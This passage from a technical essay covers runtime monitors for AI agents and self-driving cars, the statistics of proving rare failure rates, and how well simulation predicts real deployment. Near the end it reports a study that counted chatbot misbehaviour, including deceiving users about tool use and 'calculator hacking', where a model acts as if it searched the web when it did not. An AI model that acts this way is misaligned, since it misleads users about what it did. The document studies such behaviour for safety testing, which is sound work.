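The verdict on the gap stays undecided however well the car drives, because a collision could still happen. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead instead, the car hits her after 1.8 s, and both verdicts change permanently to "violated".

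Monitors can compute these verdicts by *formula progression*, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses in detail. After each event, the monitor replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. Suppose the car must start braking within a second whenever a pedestrian steps out. When a pedestrian steps out at 0.0 s, the rule becomes "start braking by 1.0 s, and keep to the original rule". If the car starts braking at 0.5 s, only the original rule remains. If it has not started braking by 1.0 s, the remaining rule is impossible to satisfy, and the monitor reports a violation.

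The rewritten rule can grow very long, so programs simplify it after each event. Amjad and colleagues proved that the method gives the right verdict at every step, provided the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A weaker simplifier is faster, but the monitor may then report some verdicts late.

For some rules, no finite record of a run can show whether the agent complied. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. A monitor can't report a violation, because the company might pay an overdue invoice tomorrow, and it can't confirm compliance, because a new invoice might arrive after every payment.

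### Rules that need the whole sequence

A shop may require its agent to ship a product only after the customer's payment is confirmed. The shipping order alone doesn't show whether the agent followed this rule, and the final result may not either. *AgentLTL* (2026) therefore checks an agent's whole trace, including whether it searched before answering, whether it read a required file, and whether everything named in its answer appears in some tool's output. An agent that guessed the right answer would pass a test of the answer but fail these checks.

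Language models are not very good at this kind of checking. Alamdari and colleagues gave them logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments in simulation, and asked which rules the agents had broken. In controlled experiments, the models were less accurate when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules.

The alternative, TRAC, uses a language model to label what happened at each step, such as "payment confirmed", and a monitor to apply the rule to the labels. With small models as labellers, TRAC matched or beat leading models that judged the logs without a monitor. The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the same monitor produced the correct answers from perfect labels, while the judging models read the rules in ordinary English. But ambiguous English wouldn't explain why the judging models became less accurate as the gap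 between events grew.

### An agent that plans medical evacuations

Kekatos and colleagues placed monitors between their simulated evacuation agent and the tools it uses. When the agent proposes an action, the system tries it on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result passes the check. Otherwise the system tells the agent why it rejected the action, and the agent can try something else. This prevents a violation, whereas the monitor of the gap at the crossing can only report a collision after it happens.

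The monitors check three kinds of rule:

- *Place*: where an aircraft may land, and which organisations' computers may hold a casualty's records.
- *Time order*: for example, clearance must come before launch, and a flight for an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report.
- *Meaning of text*: for example, whether a free-text note identifies a casualty although nobody has marked it as confidential.

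All these rules concern the past or the present, so the monitors never have to wait for later events. But such rules can't express a requirement like "the casualty must eventually reach a surgeon". The text monitor can still return an uncertain verdict, "presumably violated", because its verdict is partly a guess based on the words it finds. The operator decides in advance whether the system refuses actions with that verdict or refers them to a person.

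Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine scenarios that lead to a prohibited outcome and nine legitimate ones.

| Monitors in use | Prohibited outcomes reached | Legitimate scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one kind of rule | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 9 |
| Two kinds, depending on the pair | 3 to 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, doubtful actions referred to a person | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
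| All three, doubtful actions refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A check on each action alone, with no memory | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The check without memory did badly both at catching violations and at avoiding false alarms, because it had no record of whether the agent already had permission for what it was doing.

The researchers wrote the scenarios with their own rules in mind, which partly explains why all three kinds turned out to be necessary. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for zero out of nine extends up to 29.9%. A second suite, about an agent that plans supply convoys, gave identical figures, but the researchers deliberately copied its scenarios from the medical ones. It therefore shows that the design transfers to another task but adds little evidence about the rates.

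For a larger test, a program generated 400 cases for each task, varying distances, timing and the content of records, and adding irrelevant actions. The three kinds of rule together missed no violations and refused no legitimate cases, though the intervals for those two rates extend up to 1.8% and 2.0%. The best combination of two kinds missed 27.7% of violations. All the cases were variations on seven basic situations, so the test shows little about other kinds of violation.

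### A fault that the hand-written tests missed

The generated cases were most useful for exposing a fault in the monitor. At first it refused all 33 legitimate cases in which the agent had obtained permission before opening a channel for sharing information. Two parts of the monitor looked up the same permission under different names, so one of them never found it. The hand-written scenario for this check didn't expose the fault because it involved no permission, so the monitor was right to refuse. The team corrected the fault before producing the figures above.

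A monitor at the crossing could have a similar fault. If it braked whenever anyone was visible, it would pass every test with a pedestrian in the road, and only a test with people walking along the pavement would reveal the fault. A monitor's test suite therefore needs as much variety in its legitimate cases as in its prohibited ones.

Kekatos and colleagues also compared their time-order monitor with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. The 18 medical scenarios contain 32 moments to judge, and both programs reported violations at the same six. Since MonPoly used the team's own translation of the rules, their agreement is good evidence that the monitor applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules themselves are right.

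### What prevention costs

In another experiment, a simple planning program ran 400 simulated missions. It had information about the tools and travel times but not the rules on sharing records. Without monitors, it delivered the casualty's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With monitors, it broke no rules but delivered the record in 85% of missions. The monitors blocked at least one action in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of these and gave up in the other 60, according to the paper because no permitted facility was within reach.

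A small language model had more trouble, reaching a prohibited outcome in one of 12 ordinary missions without monitors. It reached none in 12 missions with monitors, but the monitors refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission. Many of these refusals were probably in missions that would have ended well without them.

Monitoring also takes time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, measured the delay caused by a monitor that checks requests sent between a robot's programs. Very short computing tasks typically took 6.5 times as long with the monitor, but the typical delay was only about 5 to 17 ms per task, depending on how much data each task produced. A car at 50 km/h travels at most 24 cm in that time. Kekatos and colleagues' monitors took about 5 *microseconds* per event, but they ran inside the same program as the simulation and didn't have to wait for messages.

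### Monitors for robots and cars

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried their monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Separate programs control the driving and the arm, and neither has full information about the other. The monitor enforces three rules that involve both:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
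- The gripper may not open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot received a request to open its gripper while carrying a box over five metres. It dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot drove on. The monitor also blocked an arm movement in a second test. The robot never tried to set off with its arm extended, so the tests don't show whether the monitor would have stopped it.

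Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, used a monitor to find out when a proof applies. One component of the Autoware autopilot steers the car along a planned path. Ishii proved that a simplified car can reach the next target point, within set margins of position and speed, as long as its steering and acceleration meet certain conditions. The monitor then checked those conditions in recorded runs of the real software, on 163 driving tasks in two simulators. These are the results for stretches of driving towards a target, with margins of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s:

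| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No stretch that met the conditions missed its target, at these margins or any others Ishii tried. The proof therefore seems reliable for about four-fifths of the driving. For the rest, the monitor shows that the proof doesn't apply, which is useful to know even when the car reaches its target. The analysis left out tasks that produced no log and stretches with an incomplete approach to the target, so it may understate how often the car failed.

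Monitors can also compare many agents using the same rules. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked 20 self-driving systems against Chinese traffic law as they drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often the systems break the law in ordinary traffic.

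### Rules, records and labels

Someone has to write the rules a monitor checks, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes translating ordinary language into temporal logic as laborious and error-prone. Traffic law adds to the work because it varies between places and changes over time. Jian and colleagues trained a language model to match each of 310 legal provisions to the driving situations it covers. The model found 95% of the correct matches, but about a quarter of its proposed matches were wrong, so a person would still have to check them.

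A monitor also depends on an accurate record of events. If it relies on the car's own camera, it will miss any pedestrian that the car misses. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts that distinguish "not decided yet" from "impossible to decide with this information" when a monitor receives only some of the events.

Even a complete record can have the wrong times. One action by the evacuation agent can make several facts true at once, and Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor which logs these facts one after another will misjudge time limits without producing an error. They found a misplaced event in their own data only when they ran a second monitoring program. They also stress that the monitors' guarantee holds only if every action with consequences passes through the monitors.

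When a monitor relies on a model to interpret text or images, the model's mistakes can make the monitor's verdicts wrong. Alamdari and colleagues proved that TRAC's verdicts are correct if every label is correct, but a labeller that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of getting 100 labels in a row right. For a rule that something must never happen, a single false label can cause a permanent verdict of "violated". A variant of TRAC therefore resets after each violation and continues checking.

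Testers can adjust how readily a monitor raises an alarm, but *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) found, as expected, that settings that missed fewer events in a simulated driving task also produced more false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues' text monitor searches for words on a fixed list, and they have not measured its error rate. Its success in their scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on real evacuation reports, which many people write in a hurry.

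## How many successful runs support a claim about rare failures?

Kekatos and colleagues built monitors that stopped all nine prohibited outcomes, but nine runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of almost 30%. The rarer the failures are supposed to be, the more runs a tester needs.

Let *p* be the probability that an agent fails in one run. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

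*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

At a minute each, 3 million runs would take one computer nearly six years, or a thousand computers about two days. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim.

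"95% confidence" means that an agent whose failure rate is above the bound would complete this many runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the agent's failure rate is below the bound. To estimate that chance, the tester also needs to judge how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

### What the formula assumes

The runs have to be independent. A tester who repeats 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each has made 3 million runs, but if the agent and simulator are deterministic, only 1,000 of those runs are distinct. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.3% instead of one in a million.

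The scenarios also have to come up as often in the test as they do in real use. Software testers call the real mix of situations the *operational profile*. If 1 in 50 pedestrians is running on real roads but only 1 in 5,000 is running in the simulator, a test without failures is little evidence that the agent handles running pedestrians safely.

The agent must not change during the test. Retraining the car's pedestrian detector makes it a different agent, so strictly speaking the count of successful runs starts again from zero.

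Finally, the oracle has to detect failures reliably. If it detects only half of them, the true bound is twice as high. Failures may be hard to identify in a closed loop, even with a well-designed oracle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can override a car's plan. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Deciding which requires reconstructing what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used.

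### 275 million miles

The best-known application of the formula is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the US road death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate of self-driving cars is no higher than this, a developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

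Claims about more common events take fewer miles to support. By the same method, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that they match human drivers on that measure.

The argument is older than self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complains that the RAND report mentions neither of its predecessors in aerospace, papers by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini from almost 25 years earlier.

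Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers can take far more miles. For a 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 11 billion miles, or 5 billion if the developer accepts a 50% chance of missing the improvement. So many miles are needed because small counts vary a lot by chance. Over 275 million miles, we would expect about 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with the better cars, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over 11 billion miles, we would expect about 124 and 99. The count for the better cars typically varies by about 10, so a gap of 25 stands out. Showing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

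### Where the road evidence stands

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now nearly reached the first of these figures in real driving. It reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

At least one person died in a crash during those miles. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the national death rate also includes such crashes. Even if this was the only death, the upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure of 1.09. So this method can't yet show that the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

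The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

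Waymo's 64 driverless crashes compare with about 200 that human drivers would have had. Chance alone gives the 64 an uncertainty range of roughly 49 to 82. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objects that the study sets a few dozen Waymo crashes against millions of human ones, but this worry seems misplaced because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller group. A better reason for caution is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered, across all companies.

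The formula's assumptions matter here as well. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, and in cities without much snow. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to fix how the cars deal with construction sites, according to Tucson.com. The 271 million miles also cover more than one version of the software, because Waymo releases updates. And Waymo could collect those miles only after it had put the cars on the road, a decision it based on other evidence.

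### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

In simulation, a tester doesn't have to wait for dangerous situations to turn up. *Importance sampling* draws them more often than they really occur, then gives each result less weight to compensate. If scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and the tester draws it with probability *q*(*x*), its weight is

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

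Suppose a pedestrian steps out less than 25 m ahead of the car in one of every 1,000 approaches to the crossing. The car hits her in 2% of these cases and never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 5 million runs to see 100 failures.

Now the tester makes only 10,000 runs, half of them with a late pedestrian:

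1. The 5,000 dangerous runs produce about 100 failures.
2. Each dangerous run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

This is the right answer, with the same relative precision, from 500 times fewer runs.

The estimate is wrong if the weights are wrong. For example, the tester may have taken the figure of one in 1,000 from recordings made far from any school, when the real figure is one in 200. The true failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, five times the estimate. A million runs would reduce the sampling error to about 2%, but the estimate would still be a fifth of the true value.

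In the other half of the runs, the pedestrian stepped out further away. The tester assumed that the car never fails then, but 5,000 runs without a failure only show that it fails in fewer than 0.06% of such cases, and 0.06% is 30 times the estimated overall failure rate. If one of those runs had failed, its weight of about 2 would have raised the estimate from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 4,500. Importance sampling saves runs only to the extent that the tester already knows where the failures are. It is therefore a bad choice for an agent that passes hard tests and fails easier ones, as several autopilots did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

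### Dangerous scenarios or ordinary miles?

The same weights connect scenario tests to a claim about safety. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability per scenario as the chance that the agent fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. If the tester divides all situations into classes, then

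θ = Σ θᵢ × *Op*ᵢ

where θᵢ is the chance of failure within class *i* and *Op*ᵢ is the share of real situations that belong to it. A campaign that has covered every class but doesn't know these shares can't calculate θ, so the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage.

Testing also makes an agent safer if the developer fixes the faults it exposes, but faults differ enormously in how much harm they do. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those may help less than fixing one that causes a failure every week. Testing in chosen scenarios may therefore improve safety less than ordinary driving does, even if it exposes more faults, though many testers assume otherwise.

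Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with a simple model, adapted from earlier work on software. The agent has one fault, which makes it fail with probability θ per random scenario. If any test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely. After *t* random tests, the expected failure probability is

θ(1 − θ)^*t*

Chosen scenarios replace the second θ with the detection rate *d*ᵢ in each class, where the tester runs *t*ᵢ tests:

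θ × Π (1 − *d*ᵢ)^*t*ᵢ

If the fault is equally easy to find in every class, chosen scenarios are better whenever their detection rate is higher than θ. If the fault is confined to one class and the tests are divided equally among *n* classes, chosen scenarios do better when that class makes up much less than 1/*n* of real driving, because they test it more often than ordinary driving would. Ordinary driving does better when the class makes up much more than 1/*n*.

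Splitting 1,000 tests evenly among 100 classes gives each class ten tests. If a fault causes a failure in 5% of the runs in its class, those ten tests have a 40% chance of finding it, however common the class is on the road.

| Share of real driving in the faulty class | Failure probability before testing | After 1,000 random tests | After 10 tests in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
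| 20% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 167 |

Chosen scenarios work better for the rare class, though neither method is very effective. Random testing almost certainly finds the fault for the common class, while chosen scenarios probably miss it.

The model is deliberately crude. Real agents have many faults, a repair can introduce new ones, and a sensible tester wouldn't use as many runs on a rare class as on one that makes up a fifth of all driving. But it is enough to refute the claim that scenario tests are always the better use of a budget. It is also a reason to do some of both, since nobody knows in advance which kind of fault is left.

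### Adding evidence from before the test

The formula 3/*n* gives the same result for a car with a proven emergency brake and a car built last week. *Bayesian* methods can distinguish the two because the assessor starts with a *prior*, a statement of how probable each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results.

A prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people have beliefs that detailed. The choice of prior hardly matters when the data contain many failures, but it can decide the result when they contain very few or none. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires much less detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only two statements from the assessor: how confident they are that the car meets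 a certain safety goal, and a failure rate that no car could beat, for example because tyres burst. The method then uses whichever prior fits both statements and gives the least confidence in the car.

If there have been no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets its goal *g*, or it is only just worse than the limit *p* that the assessor wants to claim. (A far more dangerous car would be easier to rule out, since it would probably have had an accident by now.) Each clean mile shifts the odds towards the first possibility, and after *n* miles

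new odds ≈ old odds × e^(*n*(*p* − *g*))

Zhao, Salako and colleagues set the limit at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. That takes ln(19/9) / (*p* − *g*), or about 69 million miles. The table adds two other starting points, worked out with the same formula:

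| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Clean miles needed to claim it is at least as safe as humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method, which is that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no test. Even in the 90% row, 69 million miles of driving only about double the odds, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior.

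In its defence, the method makes this visible, so anyone can ask where the 90% came from and try a lower number. For a modest goal, 90% confidence could reasonably come from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car, from clean simulated runs, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. The same confidence in a rate of one death per 9 billion miles seems much harder to justify, since no comparable system has a record that long. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to argue for such beliefs at that level.

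The method is also strict in two ways that the objection does not account for. First, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a lower rate than the original goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. Second, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to roughly 1.6 billion, by the same theorem. The least favourable prior is then one in which a safe car almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

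A new version of the car needs new evidence. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the new one must drive about another 19 million miles without a failure. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

The least favourable prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can be too favourable for another, such as how many deaths to expect. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious calculations can also give dangerously optimistic results when the log doesn't separate types of failure. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only the total of four failures doesn't distinguish braking unnecessarily from failing to brake for a pedestrian.

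### Which claims can simulation reach?

Simulation can often supply enough runs. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is more than 36 times the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock asked for. For language-model agents, cost is more of an obstacle. Bhardwaj estimated that each run costs $5 to $15, so the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 would cost $15,000 to $45,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would cost $15 million to $45 million.

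Simulation can support claims about narrow, well-described conditions. For example, 300,000 clean runs could show that a self-driving car hits fewer than one in 100,000 pedestrians who step out between 25 and 30 m ahead on a dry road. The tester needs to know how walking speeds vary and how distances vary within that range, but not how often such pedestrians appear. Simulation can also support claims about moderately rare failures across a whole task if the tester has good records of the cases the agent will meet, such as those a shop might keep of customers' refund requests.

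Simulation alone cannot support a claim about deaths per 100 million miles of real driving. The tester would have to be sure that the simulator omits nothing that kills someone even once in 100 million miles. For example, a car that would kill a child on a scooter every 50 million miles is nearly twice as deadly as a human driver, but if the simulator has no children on scooters, 10 billion simulated miles would include none of those deaths.

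## When does a result from simulation hold outside it?

A simulator that does include children on scooters can still get their speed wrong, or give the car's camera a picture of a child that looks nothing like a real one. To find out how much such errors matter, testers run the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and compare the results.

### Matching runs

For the crossing, the tester could use a closed track and a dummy on a moving platform. Suppose the tester runs 100 scenarios in both places:

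| | Car stops on the track | Car hits the dummy on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops in the simulator | 85 | 5 |
| Car hits the pedestrian in the simulator | 4 | 6 |

The simulator and the track tests agree in 91 scenarios, but most of these are easy cases in which neither produced a collision. The simulator missed 5 of the 11 collisions on the track, and 4 of the 10 collisions it predicted did not occur there.

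This is good enough for finding faults, since 6 of every 10 simulated failures that a team retests on the track will be real. But it doesn't support a claim that the car is safe, because 1 in 18 of the scenarios that the car passed in the simulator ended in a collision on the track.

Even if the car had stopped on the track in all 90 scenarios that it passed in the simulator, the 3/*n* formula would still allow up to 3.3% of simulated passes to be failures on the track. Adding a million clean simulated runs to these matched tests wouldn't be enough to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. The team would also need other reasons to think the simulator's errors are small, such as direct measurements of the brakes.

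Comparing traces can reveal simulator errors that comparing pass/fail verdicts would miss. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car, and the car stops 7 m from her in the simulator but only 1 m from a dummy in the same test on a track. Both runs pass, but the real car evidently needs 29 m to stop, and the simulated car only 23 m. If the pedestrian stepped out at 25 m, the simulated car would stop 2 m short of her, but the real car would hit her.

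Several measures reduce the difference between two traces to one number. The *Euclidean distance* compares the car's positions at the same moment. *Dynamic time warping* first stretches or compresses time to line the traces up, so a delay counts for little. The *Hausdorff distance* ignores time and takes the greatest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If the real car does everything half a second later than the simulated one, it can be 7 m behind at a given moment even though the Hausdorff distance is zero. Half a second matters a lot at a crossing, so the Euclidean distance is the better choice there.

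### Physics, sensors and other people

A simulator's errors can make a safe agent look unsafe or an unsafe one look safe:

| Error in | Safe agent looks unsafe | Unsafe agent looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The simulated brakes manage 5 m/s² and the real ones 6, so the simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps out at 25 m | The simulated road is always dry, so a car that drives too fast for wet roads always stops in time |
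| Sensors | A crudely drawn pedestrian confuses a detector that recognises real people | The simulator gives the car her exact position, so the car never mistakes her for a reflection |
| Other actors | The driver behind follows a fixed path and rams the car when it brakes for her | Simulated pedestrians always jump back from a fast car |

Track tests with a dummy can expose the first two kinds of error but not the third, because the dummy moves only as the tester programmed it.

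Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the simulated brakes are too weak, at 5 m/s², but the simulated car reacts in 0.27 s instead of 0.5 s. From 50 km/h it stops in 23 m, the same distance as the real car, so the simulated and real results will match in every test at that speed. From 80 km/h it needs about 3 m more than the real car. A tester therefore has to spread the matched scenarios over the whole range the claim is meant to cover, and state beforehand how much error is acceptable. For the crossing, that might be half a metre of stopping distance on dry roads between 30 and 50 km/h.

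### When simulators disagree

Track tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare one simulator with another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran a lane-keeping program in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

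MultiSim runs each scenario in two simulators during a search and favours scenarios that come close to failure in both. A failure counts as a genuine fault in the driving program if it occurs in all three of the study's simulators. By this standard, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were genuine. For a search in a single simulator, the figure was 47%, so more than half of its failures did not recur in both of the other simulators, though some of these may be flaky tests. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results, reached 65%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding a second simulator rather than from searching in both together.

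Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with track tests. If three simulators all model rain poorly, they can produce the same wrong result. A failure that shows up in only one simulator could also be real, because that simulator may be the only one that models the tyres correctly. A developer who discards such failures is assuming that the other simulators are right.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement differently, to decide when a slow, detailed simulator is worth the time. In one test case, a car has to make an emergency stop for a pedestrian crossing the road. The detailed simulator generates laser-scanner readings, and the car has to work out the pedestrian's position from them. The fast simulator gives the car the exact position, uses a simpler model of how the car moves, and takes a little over half as long.

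The method works like this:

1. The tester runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts agree.
2. A program learns from this sample to predict agreement for new scenarios.
3. During the search, scenarios with confidently predicted agreement run in the fast simulator, and all others run in the detailed one.

A search that relied on the fast simulator would miss any failure that occurs only in the detailed one. This is worse than finding a failure that occurs only in the fast simulator, which wastes some time. SimFusion therefore uses the detailed simulator in cases of doubt.

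In the same amount of time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, and it made 31% fewer detailed runs. The researchers also tried choosing between the simulators at random, and concluded from the comparison that the gain comes from predicting when the two simulators agree. But these predictions apply to one version of one driving system. If a developer retrains the car's detector, the fast simulator may become misleading in new situations, and the tester would have to repeat the first step. The method also treats the detailed simulator as the standard of truth, so that simulator's errors go unnoticed.

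### A forecast compared with real use

Comparing simulation with reality is easier for chatbots, because the developer can see what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they repeated the count on users' conversations with the new model.

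The forecasts matched real rates fairly well. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Williams and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected from random guessing.

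For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the simulation's predictions were no better on average than guessing that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same, though they were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours that guess. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A set of forecasts can correlate highly with the real rates even when one forecast is this far off, so a high correlation is weak evidence that any single forecast is accurate.

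To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues then ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations from its own release. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Most of the large errors remained. If the simulated setting had matched the real one perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Car testers could similarly replay situations from the real road in the simulator to separate errors in the simulator from errors in the operational profile.

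### Simulators that learn

World models, like the one that Cui and colleagues tested, learn from recordings instead of using equations for how cars brake or people walk. Each frame can look right even when the sequence is impossible. A car that never braked can then pass a test because a pedestrian vanished halfway across the road, or a careful driver can fail because one suddenly appeared 5 m ahead.

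Checks against simple physical limits catch the crudest simulation errors. A pedestrian who moves 3 m in a tenth of a second is travelling at 108 km/h, and a program can reject that run automatically. An error that lets cars stop on a wet road as if it were dry is much harder to detect. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few collisions, so a simulator trained on them may end a dangerous scene with a near miss, the usual outcome in the recordings.

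Language models can play the same part for agents that use tools. An unreleased coding agent can't safely work on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second model write each tool's response. They tested the simulation by showing a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulating model several aids, including the original session, a copy of the code in which it could run commands, and a database of past tool responses.

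This tests whether responses are plausible, and plausible responses can be wrong. A simulated tool might report that a test suite passed when it would have failed, and the text would show no sign of the error. The simulator and the judge were also based on the same model, GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. It is more convincing that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often with simulated tools as it had with real ones.

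### Simulated people

Many simulations include people, often played by a language model. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) checks how well this works by repeating 12 published psychology and economics experiments with models as participants. In one of them, people prefer a safe option when a choice is described as gains and a gamble when the same choice is described as losses. The study covers ten models and four ways of describing the participant, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and description.

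Its first score measures whether the models and the humans support the same conclusion about an effect. For a yes-or-no question, it is

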